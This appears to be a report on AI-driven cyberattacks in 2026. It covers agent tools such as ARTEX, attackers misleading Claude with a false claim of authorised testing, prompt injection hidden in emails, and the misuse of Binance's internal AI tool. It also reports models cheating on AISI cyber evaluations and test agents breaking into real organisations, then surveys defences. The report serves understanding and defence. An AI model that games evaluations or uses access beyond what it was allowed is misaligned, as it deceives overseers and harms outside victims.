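The count of new flaws also overstates the danger. FIRST found that only about 7% of the flaws published in 2026 were either on the known-exploited list or had a better than 10% estimated chance of exploitation. The number of flaws that organisations urgently needed to patch had stayed nearly flat, so managers had little reason to worry about the 46% overshoot. The Center for Internet Security accepts this, but argues that somebody still has to work out which 7% matter, and that the capacity to do so is now the scarce resource.

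Dismissing alarms can be a bad policy even when the dismissals are usually right. Suppose that one alarm in 20 is real, that responding to an alarm costs a firm $10,000, and that ignoring a real one costs $500,000. Over 20 alarms, a manager who ignores them all is right 95% of the time but loses $500,000, while responding to them all would cost $200,000, even though 19 of the responses would be unnecessary.

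The current warnings also rest on better evidence than most of the old ones. The prediction that the Michelangelo virus would hit five million computers was a guess, whereas AISI has run its cyber ranges repeatedly and published the failures along with the successes. But those ranges are undefended, so the results are weaker evidence of what AI could do against a defended company. The experts who discount alarms know more about that than most people who test AI models.

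### Responders with no one left to send

Companies that are hacked often hire an incident-response firm to find out what happened, remove the attackers and restore their systems. In late 2026 some of these firms ran out of staff. When a client in Asia reported a breach on 29 October, Guy Segal, chief executive of the Israeli response firm Sygnia, realised that the firm had reached its limit, according to Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026). EconoTimes' *Cybersecurity Response Capacity Tightens as October Incident Volumes Rise* (2026) reports that Sygnia turned away as many victims that day as in the first six months of the year, and that it counted three times as many attacks in October as a year earlier.

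Other firms had a quieter autumn, with volumes near the previous year's. Kobie (2026), in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*, also found disagreement about how widespread the problem was. The number of rejections may exaggerate it somewhat, because several firms can turn away the same victim. Hogg (2026), in *Cyberattack responders are booked up as agentic AI attacks surge*, describes Greg Davison spending a weekend on calls from companies under attack. The response firms Davison rang for help were all full, and each could have counted the same company.

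The mixed reports may also reflect how much spare capacity each firm had. For example, a firm with ten teams that each need two weeks per case can take 20 cases every four weeks. If it usually gets 12, a rise of half, to 18, would not force it to turn anyone away, and it may report that it is coping. If demand triples, to 36, it would have to refuse 16. Strain at these firms is therefore a late warning, because a firm with spare teams can absorb a large increase before any victim notices.

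When an incident response firm has no capacity for a new client, it normally refers them to a rival. In a correlated failure, the rival has no capacity either, so attackers stay inside some networks for longer.

Companies' own security teams are also under strain. *The humans burning out on AI's cyber frontlines* (Sabin, 2026) reports that they face a barrage of attacks, newly found flaws and false alarms. Researchers at Palo Alto Networks, a large security company, think teams will have to reorganise to handle the work (Jones, 2026, *Agentic attacks, critical flaws fuel demand for incident response*). Hiring would help only slowly, because training an experienced responder takes years.

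### Too many bug reports

AI has also made it much easier to report a flaw, or something that looks like one. Many software projects offer a bounty, a payment to anyone who reports a real flaw. In January 2026 cURL, a free data-transfer tool built into many programs, ended its bounty because poor and AI-assisted reports were taking too much of its maintainers' time. It still accepts reports by other routes. HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes, paused new submissions to its Internet Bug Bounty, which covers open-source software.

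cURL's programme received too many worthless reports, while the Internet Bug Bounty stopped because people were finding flaws faster than maintainers could fix them. That would be a problem even if every report were excellent.

Suppose a project receives 20 reports a month, five of them genuine, and each takes three hours to check. Its volunteers spend 12 hours checking reports for every real flaw they learn of. If AI raises the number to 200 reports, ten of them genuine, they learn of twice as many flaws but spend 60 hours checking reports for each one. Checking alone then takes 600 hours a month, equivalent to nearly four full-time jobs. Ending payments for reports discourages people who send them in bulk hoping to be paid for one, but it may also discourage some who would have found serious flaws.

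Better reports do not solve the second problem. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives software makers AI help in finding flaws in their own code. According to its first report, in May 2026, developers had patched under 1% of the flaws discovered. An early figure is bound to be low because fixes take time, but the project had still produced a long list of known flaws, and anyone who stole the list would have had a head start on attacking them.

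### Tests that models outgrow

The National Academies warn that AI's cyber abilities are advancing faster than the means of measuring them. No method is widely accepted for evaluating how well AI systems attack or defend, or for tracking how those abilities change. The same model can also behave differently from one run to the next, so testers learn little from a single success or failure.

AISI has had difficulty measuring leading models. The longest hacking task in its set takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Claude Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even on a restricted budget. Without the restriction, leading models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a time horizon. AISI has not replaced its estimate of 4.7 months, presumably because measuring a newer model would first require longer tasks and experts willing to spend days on each.

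AISI caps the computing models can use so that it can compare old and new ones fairly. Newer models gain more from a larger budget, so the cap understates both their ability and the pace of improvement. Cheating can have the opposite effect, because a model that finds a shortcut to the answer may get credit for an attack it couldn't carry out. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all its cyber evaluations.

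Tests can also be dangerous to run. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after some agents used their internet access to act against real people, and resumed most of its testing only around 1 October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). At METR's pace, the length of tasks that models can complete grows by nearly half in two months, so even a short pause leaves officials with figures that are noticeably out of date.

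Designing a harder test takes time as well. AISI spent five months on Zero Energy. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every 3.6 to 4.7 months, it would grow by a factor of two to two and a half in that time. Designers therefore have to aim well beyond current models for a test to be difficult even on the day it opens.

RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that models may be close to solving nearly everything in standard hacking competitions, and that future tests should include active defenders. AISI said in May that it was adding active defences to its ranges, but Zero Energy still had no security team to catch the models or lock them out. In the RAND research, one model also found a system that a different model had already partly broken into, and used that progress to save time and money. Tests of one model at a time would miss this.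 A company that only half cleans up after one AI attacker may make the next attack cheaper.

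## What have real attacks shown so far?

Attackers have used AI agents to run real break-ins since at least 2025, and such attacks became much more common in the autumn of 2026. In most cases where the cause is known, the attackers got in through ordinary weaknesses, such as stolen passwords and badly configured services. There are few confirmed cases outside the laboratory of an attacker's AI acting on a victim's AI, so real attacks are better evidence about the speed of attacks than about how AI systems interact.

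### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had disrupted a spying campaign run largely by its coding agent, Claude Code. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic's report, attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that targeted about 30 organisations and got into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work, while people made a few key decisions. The attackers had told Claude that it was doing authorised security testing.

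The campaign was unusual because Claude chose each step, carried it out and decided what to do next, instead of suggesting commands for a person to type. By the usual measures, it looked ordinary. Investigators often judge attackers by how many known techniques they use, and a later Anthropic study, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), counted 30 for this group. The median among the 832 banned accounts in the study was 16, but several low-risk accounts used more than 30. The group also relied on freely available testing tools.

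The study gave the campaign the maximum risk score of 100. The score adds little evidence, because Anthropic already knew about the campaign when it published the scoring system, and the score includes Anthropic's own assessment of the harm.

Few of the other attackers went as far. About 69% of the accounts used Claude to develop tools such as malware, but only 6.5% used it to move from machine to machine inside a victim's network. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to March 2026 to 56% in the second, although better detection may explain part of the rise. Guru and colleagues could also study only people who used Claude and got caught.

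Anthropic could ban those accounts, but most attackers who appeared in autumn 2026 used models from companies that did much less to stop them.

### ARTEX and the autumn attacks

ARTEX is a free program for testing security, which its developer published on GitHub in July 2026. The user describes a goal in plain language, and a team of AI agents looks for weaknesses, exploits them and copies data. ARTEX has no built-in model but works with many. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), an alert published on 13 November, describes malicious use since at least August. Attackers mostly chose cheap models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. These models had no observable safeguards against requests presented as penetration testing.

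Some attackers gained privileged, administrator-level access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation. They exploited mundane weaknesses, including weak administrator passwords, passwords left in the code of web pages, and services that required no login. They did especially well against neglected systems, such as old services and supplier portals. Todd, in *FBI ARTEX Alert*, describes the attackers as logging in rather than breaking in, because they often used access that organisations had already granted. Ordinary defences could still stop them. The FBI reports that security software blocked attempts to reach the servers that control a network's accounts.

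The developer took ARTEX off GitHub on 8 October after reports of abuse, but other people already had copies and the program kept spreading. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet at some point between June and late November. About 90% of them first appeared after the removal. Some of the panels belonged to researchers and legitimate testers.

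Attackers used ARTEX to steal personal data on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. They also used it against ConnectWise, a company whose software other firms use to manage their computers. According to the FBI's alert, this attack "enabled access" to more than 2,250 customers' systems. But six days later, Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reproduced a version that mentions only attempted sign-ins to those systems. Attempts can fail, so the number of customers whose systems were breached may be much lower.

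On 22 October, the European Commission detected a cyberattack that disrupted staff systems, including payroll and medical reimbursements, for more than ten days (Martin, 2026, *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*). The Commission confirmed that the attackers had used a publicly available AI tool, which POLITICO identified as ARTEX. Deccan Chronicle's *AI-Powered Cyberattack Targeted EU in October, Official Confirms* (2026) describes this as the first time the EU had reported such an attack. The Commission took several services offline to protect them, which presumably caused some of the disruption. It found no evidence of a breach affecting staff as a whole. Four weeks after the detection, a spokesperson would not confirm whether the attack had ended, according to Xinhua's *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack in October* (2026).

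Victims rarely disclose how an attack unfolded, but *Agentic Attacks* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) describes one in detail. McCarthy and Ramati, who work for Wiz, the company that analysed the Nx attack, linked a single operator to activity at more than a dozen organisations between late October and mid-November. The operator's agents tried stolen passwords, open file stores and password-reset pages in parallel. Almost every request came from a different internet address, with more than 220 used against one target, so blocking addresses achieved very little.

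At one organisation, the operator used a stolen login to get into the company's private code, and from there reached the system that automatically builds its software. That system held passwords for other systems. Separately, the operator stole the credentials of an internal program that had far more access than it should have, and used them to take over a group of servers. The agents labelled much of their work "pentest", and Wiz detected the activity with general-purpose rules.

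Amazon found that attackers stole the keys companies use to pay for AI models, then used them to run agents that searched for more keys (Greig, 2026, *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*). This is an example of compounding risk because, like a computer worm, such a scheme grows if each stolen key leads to more than one other.

### Japan's breach reports

Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October 2026, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). The daily rate rose roughly eightfold, from fewer than seven to about 52.

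Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, and Greig reports ARTEX attacks on Japanese financial institutions. But we can't tell from the number of reports how many attackers used AI, or even how many break-ins there were. If attackers broke into one supplier and 500 of its customers each filed a report, the 830 reports would represent only 331 break-ins, assuming the other 330 were separate. That would still be about three times the spring rate, but a much smaller rise.

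### The PHP flaws

On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (2026) reports that researchers had found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models. News of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers would use AI to write exploits before websites could install the fixes. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

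Five days later, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable. However, SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found no reports of mass exploitation. CISA's short deadline for exploited PHP flaws suggests that some real attacks also occurred, but it isn't evidence of many victims.

This was the kind of correlated failure that security people worry about most, and it seems to have gone fairly well. Perhaps websites patched quickly enough, the temporary limits bought time, or the flaws were harder to exploit than people feared. AI helped in at least one way, by helping researchers find the flaws before attackers could use them as zero-days against a large part of the web.

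### Binance and the victim's own AI

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.34 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The exchange's preliminary account, described in Constantin's *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (2026), involves a fake job interview, a tampered developer tool and one of Binance's own AI tools. During the fake recruitment process, an engineer downloaded a technical test containing malicious code. The attackers then moved between developers' devices until they reached a service that could authorise withdrawals. EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026) reports that the internal AI tools helped the attackers reach the devices of engineers who worked on the exchange's wallets.

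Binance's report does not show that an AI planned or carried out the theft (Makhana Mornings, *Binance’s incident report puts developer access in focus*, 2026). Ori Segal, a security executive, argued that the victim's AI tool was the only new element and that every other step could have happened without AI (The Jerusalem Post, *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, 2026).

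How new the theft was depends on how the attackers controlled the AI tool. If they gave it orders from an engineer's account, this was an ordinary case of stolen access, made worse because the account came with a powerful assistant. If they planted text that misled the tool, it was prompt injection, and protecting the engineers' passwords would not have been enough. Either way, the theft shows the risk of giving an internal AI tool access to many people's computers.

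The attack on Binance succeeded without being fast. The attackers spent months preparing, and Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026) reports that the unauthorised withdrawals then continued for nearly four hours. A loss of $6.34 billion over that time averages about $26 million a minute. If the money left at a steady rate, stopping the withdrawals an hour earlier would have saved about $1.6 billion. The attackers apparently didn't need to steal the secret keys that protect the wallets either. In its first statement, *Security Incident Update*, Binance said it had found no evidence that any keys had leaked.

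### The FBI's December warning

On 5 December the FBI extended its warning from ARTEX to AI attack tools in general. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI, and the attacks it describes don't require superhuman abilities. Since at least October, attackers have used AI tools against organisations around the world, including governments, law enforcement and other critical infrastructure.

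The FBI has observed that these tools quickly combine several minor mistakes to take control of a whole system. For example, a company's website might reveal staff usernames, an old test account might have a weak password, and that account might be able to open a file containing an administrator's password. A security team that fixes flaws in order of severity might leave all three until later, but an agent that tries every combination could use them together in an afternoon. The FBI therefore advises organisations to look for routes to their most important systems rather than only fixing the flaws with the highest severity scores.

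The FBI also warns that attackers can hide instructions in emails, invoices or customer requests that a company's AI tools will read. This is the risk most relevant to agent networks. ThreatRoundup notes that the FBI names no victims of this or any other kind of attack in the warning, and doesn't count the incidents. It also notes that people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks.

In *Cyber chief*, a press release about its 2026 annual review, the NCSC expected AI-powered attacks on the UK's critical infrastructure within two years. That forecast may be too slow, because the FBI's warning describes attackers already targeting critical infrastructure organisations worldwide. However, targeting a power company is much easier than cutting off the electricity it supplies.

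### How often did AI act on AI?

The table sets out who used AI in each case, whether an attacker's AI acted on a victim's, and how the defence failed.

| Case | Who used AI? | Did the attacker's AI act on the victim's? | Speed or ordinary weakness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Attackers | No sign of it | Familiar techniques, run mostly by AI |
| ARTEX attacks described by the FBI | Attackers | No sign of it | Ordinary weaknesses; speed left little time to respond |
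| European Commission | Attackers | Unknown | Not disclosed |
| Campaign tracked by Wiz | Attackers | No sign of it | Stolen login and excessive access |
| Japan's breach reports | Attackers, in an unknown share of cases | Unknown | Unknown |
| PHP flaws | Researchers; possibly attackers | No sign of it | New flaws and a race to patch, with no mass failure reported by 26 October |
| Binance | Victim; no proof that attackers did | Attackers misused the victim's AI, but not necessarily with AI | Ordinary deception and excessive access |
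| FBI warning, December 2026 | Attackers | Warned of, without an example | Minor mistakes, combined quickly |

None of these cases clearly shows one side's agent hijacking the other's. The closest examples are in software development, where the Nx attackers gave orders to victims' coding assistants and an account that described itself as an AI agent tried to mislead Datadog's agent. None of the cases shows an agent worm like those in the laboratory tests. The AI systems that worked together in the ARTEX attacks were all on the attacker's side.

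Some AI systems also broke into real organisations without a criminal directing them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which models under test entered outside systems. Meta and Google confirmed similar incidents, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and an Indian Express report.

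### Familiar but faster

On 24 November the NCSC gave its own assessment of the autumn attacks in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. The agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, across several sectors. Some caused downtime, while others gave attackers a foothold that people or agents could use later, according to Faisal's *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (2026).

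None of the weaknesses were new. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the agents used tools already available to a typical attacker. They were faster than people, searched more thoroughly, learned immediately from failed attempts and cost little to run, but they were also noisy and so easy to detect. The NCSC concluded that standard good practice could prevent "nearly everything" it had seen.

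This judgement deserves a lot of weight because the NCSC sees incidents across many organisations and doesn't sell security products, and its conclusion fits the cases above. When the cause of a break-in is known, it is usually something a competent security team would have wanted to fix anyway. Even companies that sell defences against AI often agree. Darktrace, for example, found AI-written malware in attacks on a flaw called React2Shell, but thought it mattered because AI made attack tools easier to produce, not because the malware was new.

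If the NCSC is right, a company responding to ARTEX should first close unused accounts and take forgotten systems offline. An expensive AI defence would help less while an agent can still log in with an old password.

However, organisations don't always follow the good practice that could prevent an attack. Verizon found that they leave most known-exploited flaws at least partly unfixed. The NCSC was also describing only the attacks it had seen, and prompt patching could not have protected the first victims of the PaperCut zero-days.

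### When speed changes the outcome

Google takes a different view from the NCSC. Its *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) calls the new attacks a "new paradigm of machine-speed intrusions". The phrase could be marketing, but there is a good argument that a familiar attack becomes a different problem once it is fast enough.

If a firm reviews its security alerts once a day, an attacker who takes two days to reach the important systems will always be caught by a review, assuming the analyst recognises the signs. An attacker who uses the same techniques and sets off the same alerts, but takes three hours, will be active during a review only one time in eight. The FBI similarly says that ARTEX is noisy enough to trigger alerts but may finish before people can organise a response.

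Speed also matters before a break-in. The NCSC's example is a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years but that an agent can find in minutes. The owner and the attackers are in a race to find it. If attackers would find such a key *a* times a year on average, and its owner *d* times a year, and the discoveries happen at random, the chance that the attackers find it first is:

*a / (a + d)*

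Suppose attackers would take five years on average to find a forgotten key, and the owner would take one year. Then *a* is 0.2 and *d* is 1, so the attackers find it first about 17% of the time. If agents cut the attackers' average to one month, *a* becomes 12 and the attackers find it first 92% of the time. To get back to 17%, the owner would have to cut their own average from a year to about six days.

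These numbers are invented, but the example shows why the two views conflict less than they seem to. In both cases, looking for forgotten keys would prevent the break-in if the owner did it soon enough, but how often the owner has to look differs. A firm that keeps its old routine could go from fairly safe to almost certain to be broken into, even if nobody invents a new attack.

The NCSC seems to accept this. In July it said that successful attacks had become more likely because activities that once took weeks could now take minutes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*. On 1 December, a week after its reassuring judgement about good practice, it told organisations to expose less to the internet and, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, to patch within hours. A year earlier, few organisations would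 have considered patching that fast standard practice.

Low cost can also change the outcome, because it lets attackers afford to target small firms, as with the adaptive worm. If an attack works on one firm in 500, cutting the cost of each attempt from $1,000 to $2 reduces the average cost per successful attack from $500,000 to $1,000.

The argument that speed could determine whether an attack succeeds is stronger than the evidence that it has already done so in many real attacks. The three-hour figure applies to "some intrusions", presumably among the fastest, while the campaign that Wiz tracked continued for weeks. Darktrace reports that attackers exploited a vulnerable cloud system within 120 seconds of it going online, but ordinary scanning programs were finding exposed machines within minutes long before language models existed. To show that speed made the difference, investigators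 would need to find cases where the victim noticed the attack and responded competently, but too late. Published accounts rarely include enough detail to identify such cases.

### What is missing from the record?

The finding that AI attacks are noisy is less reassuring than it sounds, because many victims never report an attack and some never notice it. Suppose half of all AI attacks are noisy, and defenders notice 90% of the noisy ones but only 10% of the quiet ones. Then 90% of the attacks they know about will be noisy. The NCSC warns that future tools may do more to avoid detection.

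The same problem affects the evidence about which tools attackers use. ARTEX often labels its own activity, so investigators can recognise it easily. An attacker who removed the labels, or wrote a private tool, might look like a skilled person working quickly. ARTEX may therefore be prominent in the autumn reports partly because it is easy to identify.

People can also blame AI for incidents it did not cause. In mid-November, a Microsoft 365 outage, a nationwide halt to US flights and problems at several large banks occurred within days of each other, just as the FBI published its ARTEX alert. Stanton (2026) reports in *What is ARTEX?* that no evidence linked the outages to ARTEX, and that investigators had traced several to technical faults. During the same period, hackers used a flaw in Optimizely, a tool for improving websites, to insert malicious code into the sites of at least 178 organisations.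 This attack clearly shows how one shared weakness can affect many victims, but it is not evidence about AI unless someone shows that the hackers used AI.

Much of the evidence also comes from companies that sell protection. Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) both announces the new threat and promotes Google's AI defences. In a post that also advertises Wiz's products, McCarthy and Ramati report "explosive growth", with twenty more incidents disclosed in three weeks and three times as many requests for help. The increase is probably real, since the NCSC and several incident-response firms saw one too. But disclosures can come weeks after the attacks, and a company may be quicker to mention AI once others are doing so.

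Some of these sources are not independent of each other. Wiz describes Google's threat analysts as internal partners, so reports from the two companies should not count as separate confirmation. The FBI's November alert also drew on published research by security companies, and news outlets then repeated it as an official finding. The alert's wording about ConnectWise later changed from access to attempted sign-ins, but articles based on the original version did not change.

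## Which defences could keep up, and who gains in the long run?

Defences that limit what a hijacked agent or computer can reach are the most dependable, because they work even against new attacks. AI can find flaws very cheaply, but people still have to fix them and install the fixes. In the long run, this should favour defenders if somebody maintains the software and attackers otherwise.

### Limiting how far an attack can spread

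Giving each agent only the access its job requires, a principle called least privilege, limits the damage the agent can do even if an attacker controls it completely. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six agencies from Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, describes a company that ignores this principle. Its purchasing agent has broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool the agent uses, and can then change contracts and approve payments through the agent. In the logs, this looks like a trusted agent doing its usual work, so nobody notices for some time.

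If the agent could only draft payments for a person to approve, the attacker would get no further than drafts. Checking those drafts would take staff time. Suppose 50 of the agent's 1,000 weekly requests involve a payment, and a person takes six minutes to check each one. That comes to five hours a week, or about $13,000 a year at $50 an hour, which is worth paying if it prevents a $500,000 theft at least once every 38 years. The checks are harder to justify for an agent that makes thousands of small payments, and a person who has to approve hundreds of requests a day will probably stop reading them.

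Platforms can also cap the number of hops a message makes from agent to agent, as Microsoft Research suggests. In the earlier example, where each hijacked agent contacts three others and succeeds 63% of the time, an outbreak reaches over 1,200 agents in ten hops. With a limit of three hops, it would stop at about 13. The same limit would also block a legitimate request that had to pass through five companies.

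The platform has to count the hops itself, since a hijacked agent could reset the number. It also has to recognise when a new message passes on an earlier one. In Microsoft's relayed request, the go-between wrote a new message, so the count would have restarted at zero. The platform could treat anything an agent writes as a continuation of whatever it has just read, but a busy agent reads hundreds of messages a day, so nearly everything it wrote would soon reach the hop limit.

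Limiting how many new contacts an agent can make would interfere less with normal work. Matthew Williamson of HP Labs proposed a similar limit for ordinary computers in 2002, because an infected machine contacts as many different machines as it can, while a healthy one mostly returns to the same few. Suppose a hijacked agent stays that way for ten hours, contacts three new agents an hour and succeeds one time in ten, so that it hijacks three others on average. If the platform allows only one new contact every two hours, the average falls to 0.5 and the outbreak dies out. The worm can still attack each agent's existing contacts, though, and the agents most useful for spreading it, such as a booking agent that serves new customers all day, would need exemptions.

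Microsoft Research also recommends quarantining agents that seem to be spreading suspicious messages. This could stop an outbreak early, but it depends on how the platform chooses which agents to isolate. If the platform had acted on complaints from other agents, the smear campaign in Microsoft's research would have got an innocent agent isolated. Records of which agents sent the suspicious messages would be a safer basis for the decision.

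### Keeping track of who said what

An agent with its own cryptographic key can prove who it is by signing each message, because nobody without the key can produce the same signature. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend this, along with keeping a register of approved agents and having systems refuse any agent not on it. They also recommend credentials that expire when a job is finished, so that a stolen one soon becomes useless.

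Signatures prevent impersonation, but they would have done little against the attacks in Microsoft's test. A worm's messages come from its victims, so they would carry the victims' genuine signatures. The three fake auditors also had real accounts, which anyone could open. To expose them, the register would have to link each agent to a person or company and show when several agents have the same owner. That would create more work for the platform and reduce privacy somewhat.

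Records of messages help more after an attack has started. With a full record, an investigator could trace the request for medical details back through the go-between to the attacker. If a worm had reached 13 agents that each dealt with 100 others, the platform could use the records to warn only those 13 agents' owners, instead of the owners of as many as 1,300 agents they had dealt with.

The agents shouldn't be able to alter the records. In one example from the joint guidance, an employee asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent does both because its permissions allow it. The guidance says a person should approve any deletion of logs.

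Keeping good records is hard. Agents produce long, repetitive logs in which useful information is difficult to find. The logs also contain whatever the agents discussed, so the stolen medical details could be stolen again from the logs. And when the agents belong to different companies, each company holds only part of the record.

### How useful is the joint guidance?

CISA released the guidance with its partners on 1 May 2026. Besides recommending specific controls, it tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, to increase the agents' independence gradually, and to consider whether they need an agent at all. It also says that actions that are costly or hard to reverse should require human approval, and that the system's designers, not the agent, should decide which actions those are.

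Most of this is sensible, but some of the advice could backfire in a network of agents. The guidance recommends trust scores that fall when an agent behaves oddly, but attackers may be able to manipulate those scores, as they did with reputation in Microsoft's smear campaign. It also recommends having several agents approve actions of moderate risk, which adds little if they all run on the same model and share its blind spots. For high-stakes actions, it recommends adding a human approver.

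The guidance is based on expert judgement and includes no measurements of how much its controls reduce attacks or how much useful work they prevent. According to the guidance, tests of agents' security are still so limited that reliable validation is "nearly impossible". A company could follow every recommendation and still not know how safe it was, which is a fair argument for starting with tasks where a failure wouldn't matter much.

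### Finding flaws has become cheap

Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, has published some of the best evidence on AI searches for flaws. In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 security flaws in Firefox, 14 of them high-severity, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026). A few weeks later, Claude Mythos Preview found 271. Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026) reports that 180 of these were high-severity. The share of high-severity flaws stayed at about two-thirds, so the higher count doesn't reflect a shift towards minor flaws.

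Earlier AI tools sent Mozilla many false alarms. The new system makes the model write and run a test that triggers each suspected flaw, so each report includes a demonstration that others can repeat. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes how this works for the browser's sandbox, which is meant to confine a malicious web page. To look for ways out, the model may rewrite the code inside the sandbox, as if an attacker had already taken control there. Older automatic tools rarely find flaws that allow an escape from the sandbox.

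A trial suggests that government departments can do this too. The UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a month in which nine public organisations used leading models to search their published code. They found 407 weaknesses for £13,000 in model fees, or about £32 each. They have fixed all the critical ones and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

The £32 excludes staff time. Staff had to check the findings, some of which other protections already covered. If checking and fixing each one took a day of staff time at £400, the labour would have cost about £163,000, more than twelve times the model fees. The UK government similarly concluded that finding problems isn't the same as fixing them.

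Searching once isn't enough either. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested whether models below the frontier could rediscover flaws that AI had already found in real software. The models found most of the flaws, but only when the researchers combined several scans. Using different models for the scans worked better than repeating one, because different models miss somewhat different flaws. The test gave the models the files that contained the flaws, which made the task much easier than searching a whole program. Even so, the result suggests that one clean scan is weak evidence that software has no flaws.

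Making vulnerabilities easier to search for also adds to the backlog of reports that open-source volunteers already struggle with. Pesoli (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, argues that the scarce resource is now the capacity to check reports, write patches and ship them. AI can help with the patches, as it did in DARPA's 2025 contest, but firms that install them still have to check whether they break anything.

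### Installing fixes without breaking things

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' computers, which installed it automatically. About 8.5 million of them crashed, disrupting airlines, hospitals and banks around the world. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. If it had sent the update to 1% of those machines first, then waited and checked the results, about 85,000 would have crashed.

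Sending an update to a few machines first is therefore an obvious safeguard, but it leaves the rest unpatched during the test. How long they should wait depends on how likely an attack is. Suppose a patch has a 1% chance of breaking something that would cost $50,000 to repair. Testing that reliably catches the problem saves $500 on average. If an unpatched firm has a 0.01% chance each day of an attack costing $1 million, each day of testing costs it $100 on average, so it should test for at most five days. If AI makes attacks ten times as likely, a day of testing costs $1,000, and the limit falls to 12 hours.

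The same reasoning explains why a company might let its laptops update themselves, but a hospital might not let its drug pumps do so, since a faulty patch could hurt someone. Being able to undo a patch quickly also helps, because a mistake then does less harm.

Some organisations may not want to wait for a software maker to release a patch. Adkins and colleagues imagine customers using AI to write and install their own patches for other companies' products. They point out that such a patch might be wrong or clash with the maker's next update, and that it is unclear who would be liable for any damage. The maker would also have to support thousands of customers running slightly different versions of its program.

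### Removing whole classes of flaw

A safer programming language can prevent some kinds of flaws from occurring, so they don't have to be patched one at a time. Programs written in C and C++ can accidentally read or change memory they shouldn't, and attackers have exploited such errors for decades. Languages such as Rust and Java block almost all of these errors automatically.

Google began writing more of its Android phone software in safer languages around 2019. In 2024, it reported that memory errors had fallen in number and had dropped from 76% to 24% of Android's vulnerabilities. Google achieved this mainly by writing new code in safer languages, without rewriting most of the old code. This works because vulnerabilities are concentrated in recent code. Google estimated that five-year-old code has 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code.

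Programmers still need to learn the new language and connect it to the old code. A safe language also doesn't protect against a weak password or an assistant that obeys instructions in a bug report. Most of the break-ins behind the autumn 2026 attacks would have worked just as well against programs written in Rust.

Formal proof that code meets its specification can rule out more. In 2009, Australian researchers completed such a proof for seL4, the core of an operating system. Proving its roughly 8,700 lines of code took about 20 person-years. At that rate, a program with 20 million lines would take about 46,000 person-years, so companies have mostly reserved the method for small, critical components. AI that writes proofs could greatly reduce that work, though somebody would still have to get the specification right.

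Nobody can yet prove that a language model will ignore a malicious instruction. The National Academies note that generative AI comes with no clear guarantees about its behaviour. But engineers could prove, for example, that the ordinary software around the model never lets the agent send a customer's data outside the company. That proof would hold even if an attacker had completely fooled the agent.

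### Britain's "red" and "blue" agents

The UK plans to combine several of these defences in a national system called Cyber Shield. "Red" agents would look for weaknesses in important networks, and "blue" agents would watch for and respond to attacks. The NCSC published its outline on 7 July 2026 and wants to start with government and critical sectors, according to The Stack's *The UK wants AI agents running “national-level” cyber ops*.

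According to Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield*, the system's agents would have to explain their actions, work safely under the control of either the state or the organisations that own the networks, and share what they learn. They would scan important UK internet addresses, find and fix flaws automatically, and act quickly across the country, for example by blocking a known malicious website.

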